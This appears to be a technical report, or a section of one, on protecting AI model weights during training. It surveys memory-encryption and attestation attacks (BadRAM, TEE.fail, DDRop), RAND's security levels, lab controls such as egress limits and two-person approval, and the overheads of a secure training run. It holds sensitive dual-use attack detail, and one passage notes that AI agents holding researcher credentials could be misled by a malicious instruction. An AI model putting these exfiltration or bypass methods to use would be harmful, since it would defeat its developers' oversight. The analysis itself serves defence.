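Like AES-XTS on a disk, server memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted block, and it accepts an old block as current. Anyone watching the memory can therefore tell when an earlier value returns to an address. If only a few values are possible, the watcher can build a dictionary that maps encrypted blocks to their data.

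A dictionary that matches ciphertexts to known values is useless for reading a model's weights directly, because a 16-byte block of eight 2-byte weights has up to $2^{128}$ possible values, compared with two for a yes/no flag. Some cryptographic software is more exposed because it processes a secret number a few bits at a time, so an attacker who wants the weights would do better to steal a key.

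Intel's older version of SGX, for desktop processors, resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) notes that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger protection so that SGX could cover up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

### The attacks

| Attack | Disclosed | Processors and memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
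|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Late 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP; DDR4 and DDR5 | $10 | Ability to corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP; DDR4 | $50 | Ability to read and write SGX-protected memory, and to corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX; DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key that signs SGX attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
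| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; DDR5 | Under $200 | Control of TDX virtual machines and forged TDX reports; a more limited effect on AMD |

BadRAM works without an interposer by altering the small chip on a memory module that describes the module to the processor at startup. *When Memory Lies*, a talk on the attack, explains that this change made the processor detect extra memory that didn't exist. The extra addresses led to memory already in use, which gave the attacker a second route to protected pages. SEV-SNP's table of page owners is organised by address, so it did not block this route.

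According to *Rogue Memory*, a web page about BadRAM, Intel's TDX and the server version of SGX already checked for such duplicate addresses at startup. heise online's *BadRAM* says that Intel's processors are affected in principle, but that attackers have fewer options on them.

Intel and AMD issued software fixes after BadRAM, but the next year KU Leuven, whose researchers had worked on BadRAM, announced a way around the fixes called Battering RAM. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so a check at startup finds nothing wrong. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they later flip a switch to make the interposer redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. SecurityWeek gives the equipment costs of both attacks.

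WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, gives attack times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. TEE.fail also defeated AMD's newer feature for hiding encrypted memory, because the feature hides it only from the host's software, not from someone with a probe on the memory connection.

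*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest attack, in which an interposer blocks writes to memory. The module keeps the old data, which the processor later reads as current. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which a careful operator might notice. The DDRop interposer runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

TEE.fail and DDRop require both root access to the server's software and physical access to its hardware. A remote intruder or a courier would have at most one of these, but a single employee at a small computing centre may have both.

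### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than one leaking server

An attacker who can read one server's memory can expose the jobs on that server and any others that share their keys. A stolen attestation key can also affect jobs on machines the attacker has never touched, because remote users can no longer tell genuine protected hardware from an imitation.

Intel's SGX and TDX attestation both depend on one enclave signed by Intel, whose key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false reports that any software was running under TDX, whatever the computer was really running. According to the Ritual employee's post, one of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still received Intel's highest trust rating.

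Suppose an attacker has root on the storage servers of Alice's cluster and owns a suitable Intel server. The attacker extracts the attestation key from their own server and copies Alice's encrypted dataset from the cluster. They then use the attestation key to forge a report containing the attacker's public key and the measurement Alice's key server expects, and the key server releases her LUKS key. Guards at the cluster would not stop this attack, because the attacker physically tampered only with their own server. But the key server could reject the forged report if it accepted only reports with the identifiers of the cluster's chips.

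Sakurai lists SGX and TDX among the designs that keep attestation keys in main memory. In SEV-SNP, a separate processor signs the attestation reports, and Chuang and colleagues do not report stealing AMD's attestation keys. On EPYC Milan, AMD's first SEV-SNP generation, an attacker doesn't need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) first described the software-only attack on the secret behind those keys.

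Another TEE.fail test showed that protecting attestation keys would not be enough. Secret, a blockchain network, gives the same master key to all the machines that validate its transactions. Chuang and colleagues stole a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking attestation. A large training job would have a similar weakness because its virtual machines all hold the same dataset key.

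### What TEE.fail showed about NVIDIA GPUs

Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own, together with a forged TDX report. Their test programs, a notebook server and a front end for a language model, passed both checks while running with no TEE protection. The researchers did not report extracting a key from a GPU or reading its memory.

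An authentic GPU report therefore may not describe the GPU that will receive Alice's weights. If the attacker forges the report on the virtual machine, nobody has reliably checked that machine's encrypted connection to the GPU. The attacker could then send Alice's job to an ordinary GPU with confidential mode off and copy the weights from it.

### The vendors' reply

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for Battering RAM or WireTap. It explained that its server memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", a limit it had published in 2021. Intel takes the same position on DDR5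 in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD rules out mitigations for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

The reply is fair based on the technical documents. It is less consistent with cloud companies' promise of protection from their own staff, since some of those staff replace memory modules as part of their job.

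On a rented cluster, encrypted memory still protects Alice from a user who has gained root or an intruder with an administrator's password, provided her key server recognises the cluster's own chips. But she has to trust the operator to keep anyone with root away from the hardware, and she can't easily check that it does. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and argues that fitting an interposer there would involve a chain of people who might reveal it. This is a good argument about a large cloud company but a weaker one about a university machine room, where the person with root may also replace the memory modules.

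Memory encryption's guarantees exclude physical attacks, but this matters much less if the model's owner guards the machines. The owner decides who enters, can require two people at every open server, and has a complete list of the chips. The remaining threat is then mainly people who have root access but can't enter the room, whom memory encryption is designed to stop. An employee with both root and physical access could still defeat it.

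Guards can't stop attacks that use only software. In BadAML, an attack the same post describes, the host gives configuration tables containing code to the virtual machine, whose kernel runs the code with access to its private memory. A single administrator could therefore carry out the attack without physical access to the hardware. Alice's measurement should cover these tables, which TDX firmware can record if it is configured correctly.

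### Fixes and revocation

Firmware could check for BadRAM at startup, but it can't fix the memory encryption. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could fix it on current processors. As extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect addresses, Intel recommends an integrity mode available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, but an integrity code alone can't detect a replay. A full fix requires new hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for that.

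Once someone discovers that an attestation key has been stolen, the manufacturer can revoke it, and key servers that check for revocations will then reject it. Sakurai adds that the manufacturer may take time to act on a report, so the organisation that runs the machines should be able to withdraw its own approval immediately.

Intel also lets an owner reset a machine's SGX identity. A key server that accepts only current, approved identities will then reject reports forged under the old identity. Resetting is a sensible precaution for second-hand servers or after a suspicious visit, but the new key is as exposed to an interposer as the old one.

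### Proving where a machine is

Ordinary attestation shows which software a machine started but not who has custody of it. Chuang and colleagues report that, since TEE.fail, several blockchain projects have begun to require evidence of location or to list approved processors.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Only SEV-SNP, and apparently only cloud providers |
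| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Only SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses, and 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations that keep a joint register | People have to inspect machines, and new entries need a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | Users have to trust that organisation's physical security |

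*Proof of Cloud* (2025) first proposed the TPM-based method and is separate from the alliance's register. The comparison largely follows Sakurai, who designed TEE Anchor at the Japanese company Acompany and prefers it.

TEE Anchor would suit an HPC centre because it is simple. The centre signs a certificate for each processor's permanent identifier. Alice's key server checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the certificate. In Sakurai's tests, this extra check took about 5 milliseconds. For a single cluster, storing a list of identifiers on the key server would achieve much the same result.

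According to the Ritual employee's post, Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine is running in its cloud, but Google offered no such statement for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines. So anyone could run Google's published firmware on a TDX server in a basement and produce attestation that looked the same as attestation from Google's cloud. The post also says that Intel had not released its tools for ownership endorsements, but Sakurai's later paper reports that Intel now ships them.

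Proof of custody may also help with a problem in attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which describes how an attacker could silently divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. Sakurai argues that checking the chip's identifier would prevent diversion to a machine outside the approved organisation.

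None of these methods can prove that nobody has opened an approved server. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. If a technician steals the attestation key of an approved Intel server, forged reports will carry an approved identifier and pass every check until someone revokes it.

### Locked racks and tamper detection

Sensors inside a chip's package could detect some physical attacks. AMD has announced Versal chips with a second layer of silicon that monitors for tampering and prevents the chip from starting if someone removes the layer. These are adaptive chips for uses such as defence and networking, not server processors, and samples are due in the second half of 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. Even on a server processor, such a layer would not necessarily detect an interposer in a memory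 slot.

For now, a centre has to rely mainly on locks, cameras and sensors on rack doors. DDRop takes only minutes to install, so an occasional patrol could easily miss someone installing it. A server normally has to be off before anyone can change its memory, so an unexplained shutdown is a useful warning. The centre can then take the server off the approved list until two people have inspected its memory slots.

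## Security plans for model weights at RAND and the AI laboratories

Two-person rules also appear in plans to protect the most valuable AI models, but those plans are designed against attackers with far more money and patience than those a university cluster usually faces. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024), sorts attackers and defences into five levels, and later plans use its terms. RAND interviewed 32 people for it, including government security officials and staff of leading AI companies.

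### What the attackers want

GWDG designed Secure HPC to protect one group's data from everyone else on the cluster, including an attacker who already had root on the login nodes. RAND instead studied how a thief anywhere in the world might steal a company's very valuable model weights. Its list of 38 methods includes exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. A USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device sells for $180.

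The weights are worth this effort because they are the product of a very expensive training run. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but RAND considers this harder to keep secret because it is a small amount of information that many engineers have to know.

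RAND's plan deals only with theft. It leaves out poisoned training data and damage to a model, so it would not cover the sabotage at ByteDance. Secure HPC at least aims to protect a job's integrity as well as its secrecy.

### The five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Login with a second factor, access logs, encryption of weights where practical |
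| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, a key management system, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people, software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
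| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Higher levels have more layers of defence because a company has to expect several to fail against state hackers, who may know many flaws that nobody else has found.

RAND based the levels on the judgement of experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but agreed less as the levels rose. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL1 and SL2 are therefore a fairly dependable checklist, but SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed guesses.

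Many shared clusters would struggle to meet even SL2. SL2 includes disk encryption, which LUMI's published list of protections does not mention. It also forbids sending weights over unencrypted channels. Taken literally, this rule would prevent sharded training on an ordinary interconnect, because every node sends its part of the weights unencrypted at each step. RAND may have meant only copies between sites.

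### Insiders and spare copies

RAND ranks attackers by their resources and abilities. This works well for outsiders but poorly for administrators, since someone with root already has the access that an outsider would spend money to get. RAND groups insiders with criminal organisations because it estimates that both take a similar investment to stop. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

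A state can also recruit an insider, so SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity, and SL5 requires supervision of everyone who enters the data centre. A company that has only reached SL3 may be safe from a disgruntled administrator but still lose its weights to one who has help from a foreign intelligence service.

RAND's main advice on insiders is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of its experts insisted that the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests easing the conflict by letting people use a model without being able to copy it. For example, a researcher could send it test questions through a program that returns only the answers.

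A simple interface that never changes suits a finished model better than one in training. Researchers write the training program themselves, and it has to read and change every weight. A company can restrict who starts the program and where it may save files, but can't reduce it to such an interface.

RAND also recommends that companies keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. A thief needs only the least protected copy. This recommendation is difficult to follow during training, which keeps producing copies. A job that saves a checkpoint every hour accumulates 24 a day unless it deletes the old ones, and researchers may move some to other storage to test the model or start a side experiment.

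### Confidential computing as an SL4 measure

The experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production. RAND's judgement is now partly out of date because NVIDIA has since extended its confidential computing from single GPUs to larger groups of GPUs.

Physical attacks on encrypted memory are a more serious problem at SL4 than at lower levels, because a state can recruit a technician or get its own agent into the building. RAND's plan also relies on physical security. SL4 requires more guards than SL3, a careful record of everyone who enters and a ban on devices near the machines. An attacker would have to get past these precautions to use an interposer.

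### Proposals for SL5

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who also worked on the RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach it. Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If he is right, criminals may soon be able to carry out attacks that RAND expected only from states, and a company that met SL3 in 2024 could become less secure even if its defences stay the same.

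More than 50 participants from AI laboratories, chip makers, data centres and the national security world are working on a roadmap and a standard for Security Level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in March and updated in June, contains 43 controls adapted from NIST's general catalogue. Its target date for reaching this level of security is 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan these years ahead, whereas they can start requiring a second approver within weeks.

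A training cluster could meet SL5 more easily than a chat service could, because it does not serve customers and so could run on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND calls for such a network for all weights that are not in production use. Researchers would still have to bring in code and data and take out results. RAND's rules for these transfers are meant to stop even someone with approved access from leaving the room with a large amount of data.

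An isolated network protects knowledge about how to train a model less well than it protects weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies the earlier approach to training methods and design knowledge, and identifies 44 methods of attack. An employee can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation, without copying a file. An administrator might also learn one by reading the job scripts in Slurm's queue. RAND considers such knowledge far harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

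### Anthropic's limit on outgoing data

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a level on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in use at the time, tied each level to a model's capabilities and required stronger protection for a model that crossed a capability threshold.

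Most of the measures are common at security-conscious companies. The exception, which Anthropic calls experimental, is a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model's weights are so large that a slow connection can delay a thief for days or months, though it would not noticeably delay the theft of something as small as a password.

For a model with 70 billion weights, a full checkpoint at 14 bytes per weight has a size of $S = 980 \times 10^9$ bytes. If only $r = 10^6$ bits can leave each second (1 Mbit/s), sending the checkpoint takes

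$$t = \frac{8S}{r} = \frac{7.84 \times 10^{12}}{10^{6}} = 7.84 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds},$$

or about 91 days. The working weights alone, at 2 bytes each, take about 13 days. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a common way of shrinking a finished model at some cost in quality, reduces the time further.

| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
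| Full checkpoint | 980 GB | 91 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| Working weights | 140 GB | 13 days | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 35 GB | 3 days | 47 minutes | 28 seconds |

Anthropic does not say how low its own limit on data transfer rates is. It called the controls preliminary and expected that rates would eventually be low enough that removing the weights before someone noticed would be very difficult.

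The limit only delays a theft, so its value depends on how quickly the company detects the transfer. Thirteen days is a long time for an alert team watching a connection that should be almost idle, but according to RAND, most advanced state-backed intrusions go undiscovered for years. A thief who uses a tenth of the permitted rate to avoid notice would need about 130 days to copy the working weights.

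The company has to apply the limit to all outgoing traffic combined, because ten connections at 1 Mbit/s each could carry out the working weights in a little over a day. It also has to enforce the limit somewhere that root on a compute node can't change it. A separate gateway would work, but its administrator could raise the limit. RAND wants SL4 companies to enforce the limit in hardware for this kind of reason. The limit doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

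RAND's experts had what RAND calls a heated debate about whether such limits work and whether a business could operate under them. The answer probably depends on what the machines do. At four bytes per token, 1 Mbit/s carries about 31,000 tokens a second, which a popular chat service could easily exceed. A cluster that only trains models mostly needs to send out logs and measurements. It also needs to send out the finished weights, but the company can handle that as a rare, supervised exception.

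A shared research cluster could not impose the same limit on everyone, since a user downloading a terabyte of simulation results would have to wait 93 days. The limit would also do little to protect medical data. A small part of a model's weights is usually worth very little, but the loss of a single patient's record is a breach, and an attacker could copy out a recording of one person's sleep from GWDG's test collection, at about 0.36 GB, in 48 minutes.

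### Two-person approval and the people outside ASL-3

Suppose Alice now works for an AI company and needs access to the weights. Under the system Anthropic describes, she has to identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person to authorize the request at that moment. The access she gets expires automatically. An intruder who has stolen her password can't complete these steps alone. To steal the weights herself, Alice has to involve a colleague and leave a record of her request.

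The second person judges the reason Alice gives for her request. Even if that reason is true, Alice can copy the weights while she has access for legitimate work. The procedure also does not stop an administrator from reading the weights from a machine's memory during someone else's approved job, because that administrator never makes a request.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against employees as well as outside attackers, but a footnote limits this to "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. An employee who has permanent access, or can ask for temporary access, is a "sophisticated" insider and out of scope. Employees working for a foreign state and state hackers who target the company specifically are also out of scope.

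This exclusion covers most of the people that a defence against administrators is concerned with. A training cluster's administrators need ongoing access to the machines, and its researchers can request it. ASL-3 is therefore narrower than RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders.

The exclusion means that Anthropic could meet its own standard without showing that its controls would stop these employees. They are still subject to some control, since two-person approval applies to people who can request access. Anthropic said it would continue to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

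### OpenAI's call for trusted hardware

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls on industry, researchers and governments to develop six kinds of protection. The first is trusted computing on GPUs and other AI chips. OpenAI wanted GPUs to prove their identity, and weights to stay encrypted until they reached a GPU. It also wanted to encrypt weights for particular GPUs, so that a thief could not use them on any other machine.

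OpenAI rented its research machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud, so it faced some of the same risks as a scientist on a shared cluster. It wrote that the weights must be out of reach of unauthorized cloud engineers and data-centre technicians, and of anyone who had stolen their credentials or recruited them. It was also interested in remote switches that could cut off a data centre or erase its data after a break-in. Such a switch would need careful protection, because a saboteur could use it to destroy a training run.

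A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described the company's existing protections, which were more conventional. The company's clusters use Kubernetes, software that assigns containers to machines much as Slurm assigns batch jobs. Access to stored weights requires approval from several people and expires after a set time. Programs can connect only to approved internet destinations.

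An approved list of destinations doesn't limit how much data can leave, so an attacker who controls an account at one of them can send the weights there at full speed. A bandwidth limit alone slows the transfer but lets the attacker send the weights anywhere. A company would do well to have both. OpenAI also allows exceptions to its controls when research requires them, and substitutes other safeguards. This is understandable in a laboratory whose systems constantly change, but each exception gives an attacker something else to look for.

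The hardware has developed since then. VentureBeat describes AMD's Helios as an open-standards alternative to NVIDIA's protected racks. It is less clear how much of this hardware OpenAI uses. In an undated safety update, OpenAI said it was exploring confidential computing for GPUs. In August 2026, the company was advertising for a hardware security architect to help align new hardware with its trusted-computing requirements.

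That month, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI would strengthen its protection against theft, particularly the encryption of Astra's weights. Encryption could mean anything from encrypted disks to encrypted GPU traffic, so the announcement does not establish that OpenAI trains its models inside trusted execution environments.

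Anthropic has worked on confidential computing too, and published a design with the security company Pattern Labs. It covers inference, not training.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's set of rules for dealing with severe risks from its models. The April version, 3.1, is the fourth since May 2024, according to the company's version list.

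Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework raises the standard for models that people could misuse to "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, describes this as RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Those are largely the attackers whom RAND assigns to SL3, so SL2+ could mean nearly all of SL3 or only a few controls beyond SL2. The analysis also finds the governance section thin and says that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

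### What outsiders can verify

The laboratories' documents mix measures already in use with plans and general promises. Anthropic says it uses two-person approval, and OpenAI says it uses a list of approved destinations. Anthropic also planned to reach much lower outgoing rates. OpenAI makes broader promises for its projects with foreign governments, including hardware-backed security and a rule that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval. It does not explain how a government or anyone else could check this.

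Anthropic says that auditors reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also holds several general security certificates, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks in May 2025. OpenAI reports that a leading consultancy tried to break into its research environment. These statements make it more likely that the controls exist, but they leave out whether the auditors or testers started with an administrator's rights and how far they got.

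The companies have a good reason to withhold details. OpenAI does not describe how it detects intruders, since a description would help them avoid detection. But secrecy prevents the kind of scrutiny that Secure HPC allows. Anyone can read GWDG's papers and notice that its image server holds a private key. A comparable weakness at an AI company might remain unknown until an employee or an intruder found it.

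### When users and operators work for the same company

On a university cluster, Alice controls her data and the administrators work for somebody else. Encrypted memory and attestation help because she can keep the key and release it only to her own program. At an AI laboratory, Alice and the administrators have the same employer, which owns the weights. The company has to protect the weights from its researchers as well as its administrators, and encrypting a job against the host does not stop the researcher who wrote the job from taking them.

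Alice could add a line to her training program that sends the weights to another machine. Attestation would still pass, because the protected machine would be running the program she submitted. A limit on outgoing data might delay her, but she could hide a copy inside the company and wait for an easier way to get it out.

A company could close part of this gap by combining attestation with code review. A second person would review the training program, and the key server would release the weights only to a machine whose measurement matched the reviewed version. If Alice changed the program after approval, she would lose access to the weights. The same check would make sabotage harder, since anyone altering a colleague's training code would also have to get the change past a reviewer.

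Existing controls partly achieve this. Anthropic requires extra reviews and signed changes for some sensitive code, and OpenAI requires several people to approve changes to the software that runs its clusters. Reviewing every experiment as closely would take much more work, because researchers may change their code many times a day. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine changes.

AI agents with a researcher's credentials can start any job and change any code that the researcher can, so they need the same limits as a human insider. Approval by a second agent would add little protection if the same malicious instruction could mislead both.

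Laboratories that rent machines need encrypted memory and attestation to keep out the cloud company's administrators, and approvals, code review and limits on outgoing data to guard against their own staff. A reviewer can't see what a cloud technician does to a server, and an encrypted server will still run a program that steals the weights if the laboratory has approved it.

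## A month-long training run under each defence

Suppose Alice's team trains a model with 70 billion weights for 30 days on 2,048 GPUs, in 256 nodes of a cluster that other groups also use. Nobody seems to have published measurements of such a run under any of these defences. Figures marked "arithmetic" are published measurements scaled to this size, assuming that overheads and failures grow in proportion to the machine's size.

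A training run much like Alice's has been done without the defences. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 70-billion-weight Apertus model trained for about three months on 2,048 GPUs, and at times on up to 4,096. At the reported 723 tokens per second per GPU, we calculate that Alice's month on 2,048 GPUs would cover about 3.8 trillion tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a later 70-billion-weight run on 512 four-GPU nodes of Alps while unrelated users shared the machine.

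### Saving the checkpoints

A full checkpoint of Alice's model is 980 GB. The write times here are calculated from speeds measured at Göttingen. Writing the checkpoint through one encrypted LUKS volume on BeeGFS would take about 25 minutes, compared with 5 without encryption. Writing it through GoCryptFS on 80 nodes would take 2.5 minutes, compared with 1.7 without encryption.

How much this matters depends on how often the job saves. Frequent saves waste time, and infrequent ones waste work when the job crashes. If each save stops training for a time $\delta$, the job saves at intervals of $\tau$, and failures come on average once every $M$, the share of time lost is roughly

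$$f(\tau) = \frac{\delta}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}.$$

The second term accounts for crashes, each of which destroys half an interval's work on average. The loss is smallest at $\tau = \sqrt{2\delta M}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\delta/M}$. This choice of $\tau$ is the Young–Daly rule, which the Apertus team used to choose its interval. The table applies the rule to Alice's run with one failure a day.

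| Route to storage | Time per save (arithmetic) | Best interval (arithmetic) | Time lost (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node, unencrypted | 5.4 min | 2.1 hours | 8.7% |
| One node, LUKS volume | 25 min | 4.5 hours | 19% |
| 80 nodes, unencrypted | 1.7 min | 1.1 hours | 4.8% |
| 80 nodes, GoCryptFS | 2.5 min | 1.4 hours | 5.9% |

Encryption through a single volume would cost Alice about three days of her month, and encryption through GoCryptFS about eight hours (arithmetic).

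The rule overstates the loss if training can continue during a save. Apertus wrote its checkpoints in the background every 250 iterations, with a small dip in speed. A 25-minute save could run in the background too, but one node would have to collect data from the other 255 and write it all. Göttingen's test node had 376 GB of memory, so it could not have held the whole checkpoint at once.

A file system built for AI would change these figures greatly. Göttingen's BeeGFS had 14 storage servers. Lablup, a Korean infrastructure company, describes a 63-node cluster with NVIDIA B200 GPUs in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The cluster's storage can accept 250 GB a second, but checkpoint writes peaked at 31 to 43 GB a second. At those peak speeds, Alice's checkpoint would take 23 to 32 seconds (calculated).

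Encryption need not slow such a system much if each node encrypts its own part. Each of Alice's 256 nodes has 3.8 GB to save. One Göttingen node running ten processes wrote 1.6 GiB a second through GoCryptFS, and at that rate each part would take a little over two seconds. A single LUKS volume is limited to one node's speed, however fast the storage is.

These estimates could still miss a problem that appears only at full scale. On Lablup's cluster, starting a 60-node job took more than eight hours at first, although tests on two to four nodes had gone well. The program was meant to read large files from beginning to end, but the storage received many small, scattered requests. An encrypted layer also changes how requests reach the storage, so Alice should test it on all 256 nodes before the month begins.

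### How often the run would stop

Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 is the usual reference for interruptions. Lablup cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta.

| Run or cluster | Reported rate | Stops in Alice's month (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
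| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 29 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 18 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 49 |
| Lablup's cluster, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 38 |

One stop a day is therefore still a sensible figure for planning. The rates don't improve steadily, and Meta's interruption rate per GPU was nearly three times as high at 100,000 GPUs as at 32,000. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU run, and GPU memory was the most common cause.

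### Restarting at three in the morning

Restarting a large job is slow even without added security. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which setting up communication among 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds. Meta's modified software takes 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. Either way, the 6.6 seconds that Secure HPC adds to a job hardly matter. The harder problem is that each new job needs a fresh token and a valid signature from Alice.

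On Alps, the Apertus team queued a chain of Slurm jobs, each starting when the last one ended, so nobody had to be awake to start the next job. But automatic restarts often fail. Lablup counted 73 attempts in 12 chains of automatic retries, or about six per chain, and only a third of the chains succeeded. If training stopped 30 times in a month and each stop took six attempts, Alice might need 180 tokens and 180 signed scripts.

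She could keep a colleague on call to restart the job by hand. Lablup's median downtime was 3.3 hours when people restarted the job and 1.9 hours with automatic recovery. Over 30 stops, the extra 1.4 hours per stop would add up to 42 hours, or 6% of the month. This is a rough estimate because the sample was small and people may have handled the harder failures.

An automatic signer would save those hours. This program would notice a failure, get a new token, put it into the script, and encrypt and sign the result. It would need Alice's signing key and her permission to create tokens, so anyone who controlled it could run any program on her data. If it ran on the cluster, an attacker with root there could use it to forge her jobs, which her signature is supposed to prevent. It would be safer at her own institution, with permission to sign one fixed script a few times a day before it has to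 alert someone. An attacker on the cluster could then cause needless restarts but could not change what runs.

Alice could instead sign 200 scripts before the run, each with its own token, and queue them all. The tokens would have to last a month, though Nolte and colleagues recommend short-lived ones. An attacker with root on the login node couldn't read them but could submit several scripts at once. Two copies of the job might then write to the same checkpoint files.

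The best way to save tokens is to avoid submitting new jobs. If the job's own launcher restarts the crashed processes, they can use the keys already on the nodes. *Leto* (2026) cites estimates that a restart on the same hardware is enough for 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. For the rest, Alice could reserve spare nodes inside her job. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60 training nodes, and the same ratio would give Alice about 13. Spares are a particular problem for GWDG's scheme, which gives each node its own private key, because a replacement node can't decrypt a script encrypted for the broken one.

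With attestation, the run needs neither tokens nor a signer. A full restart would require reports from 256 virtual machines and 2,048 GPUs (our calculation). If her key server or the service that checks the reports were down, the run would have to wait.

Each restart also gives someone who controls the storage a chance to roll the run back by replacing the newest checkpoint with an older one. With one stop a day, the attacker gets about 30 chances. The job should therefore send the number and fingerprint of each new checkpoint to Alice's key server or signer, and resume only from the latest one recorded there. Alice needs a way to make exceptions, because teams sometimes roll back a run on purpose. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of models from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a monitor that can restart a run or roll it back when the model's error behaves strangely.

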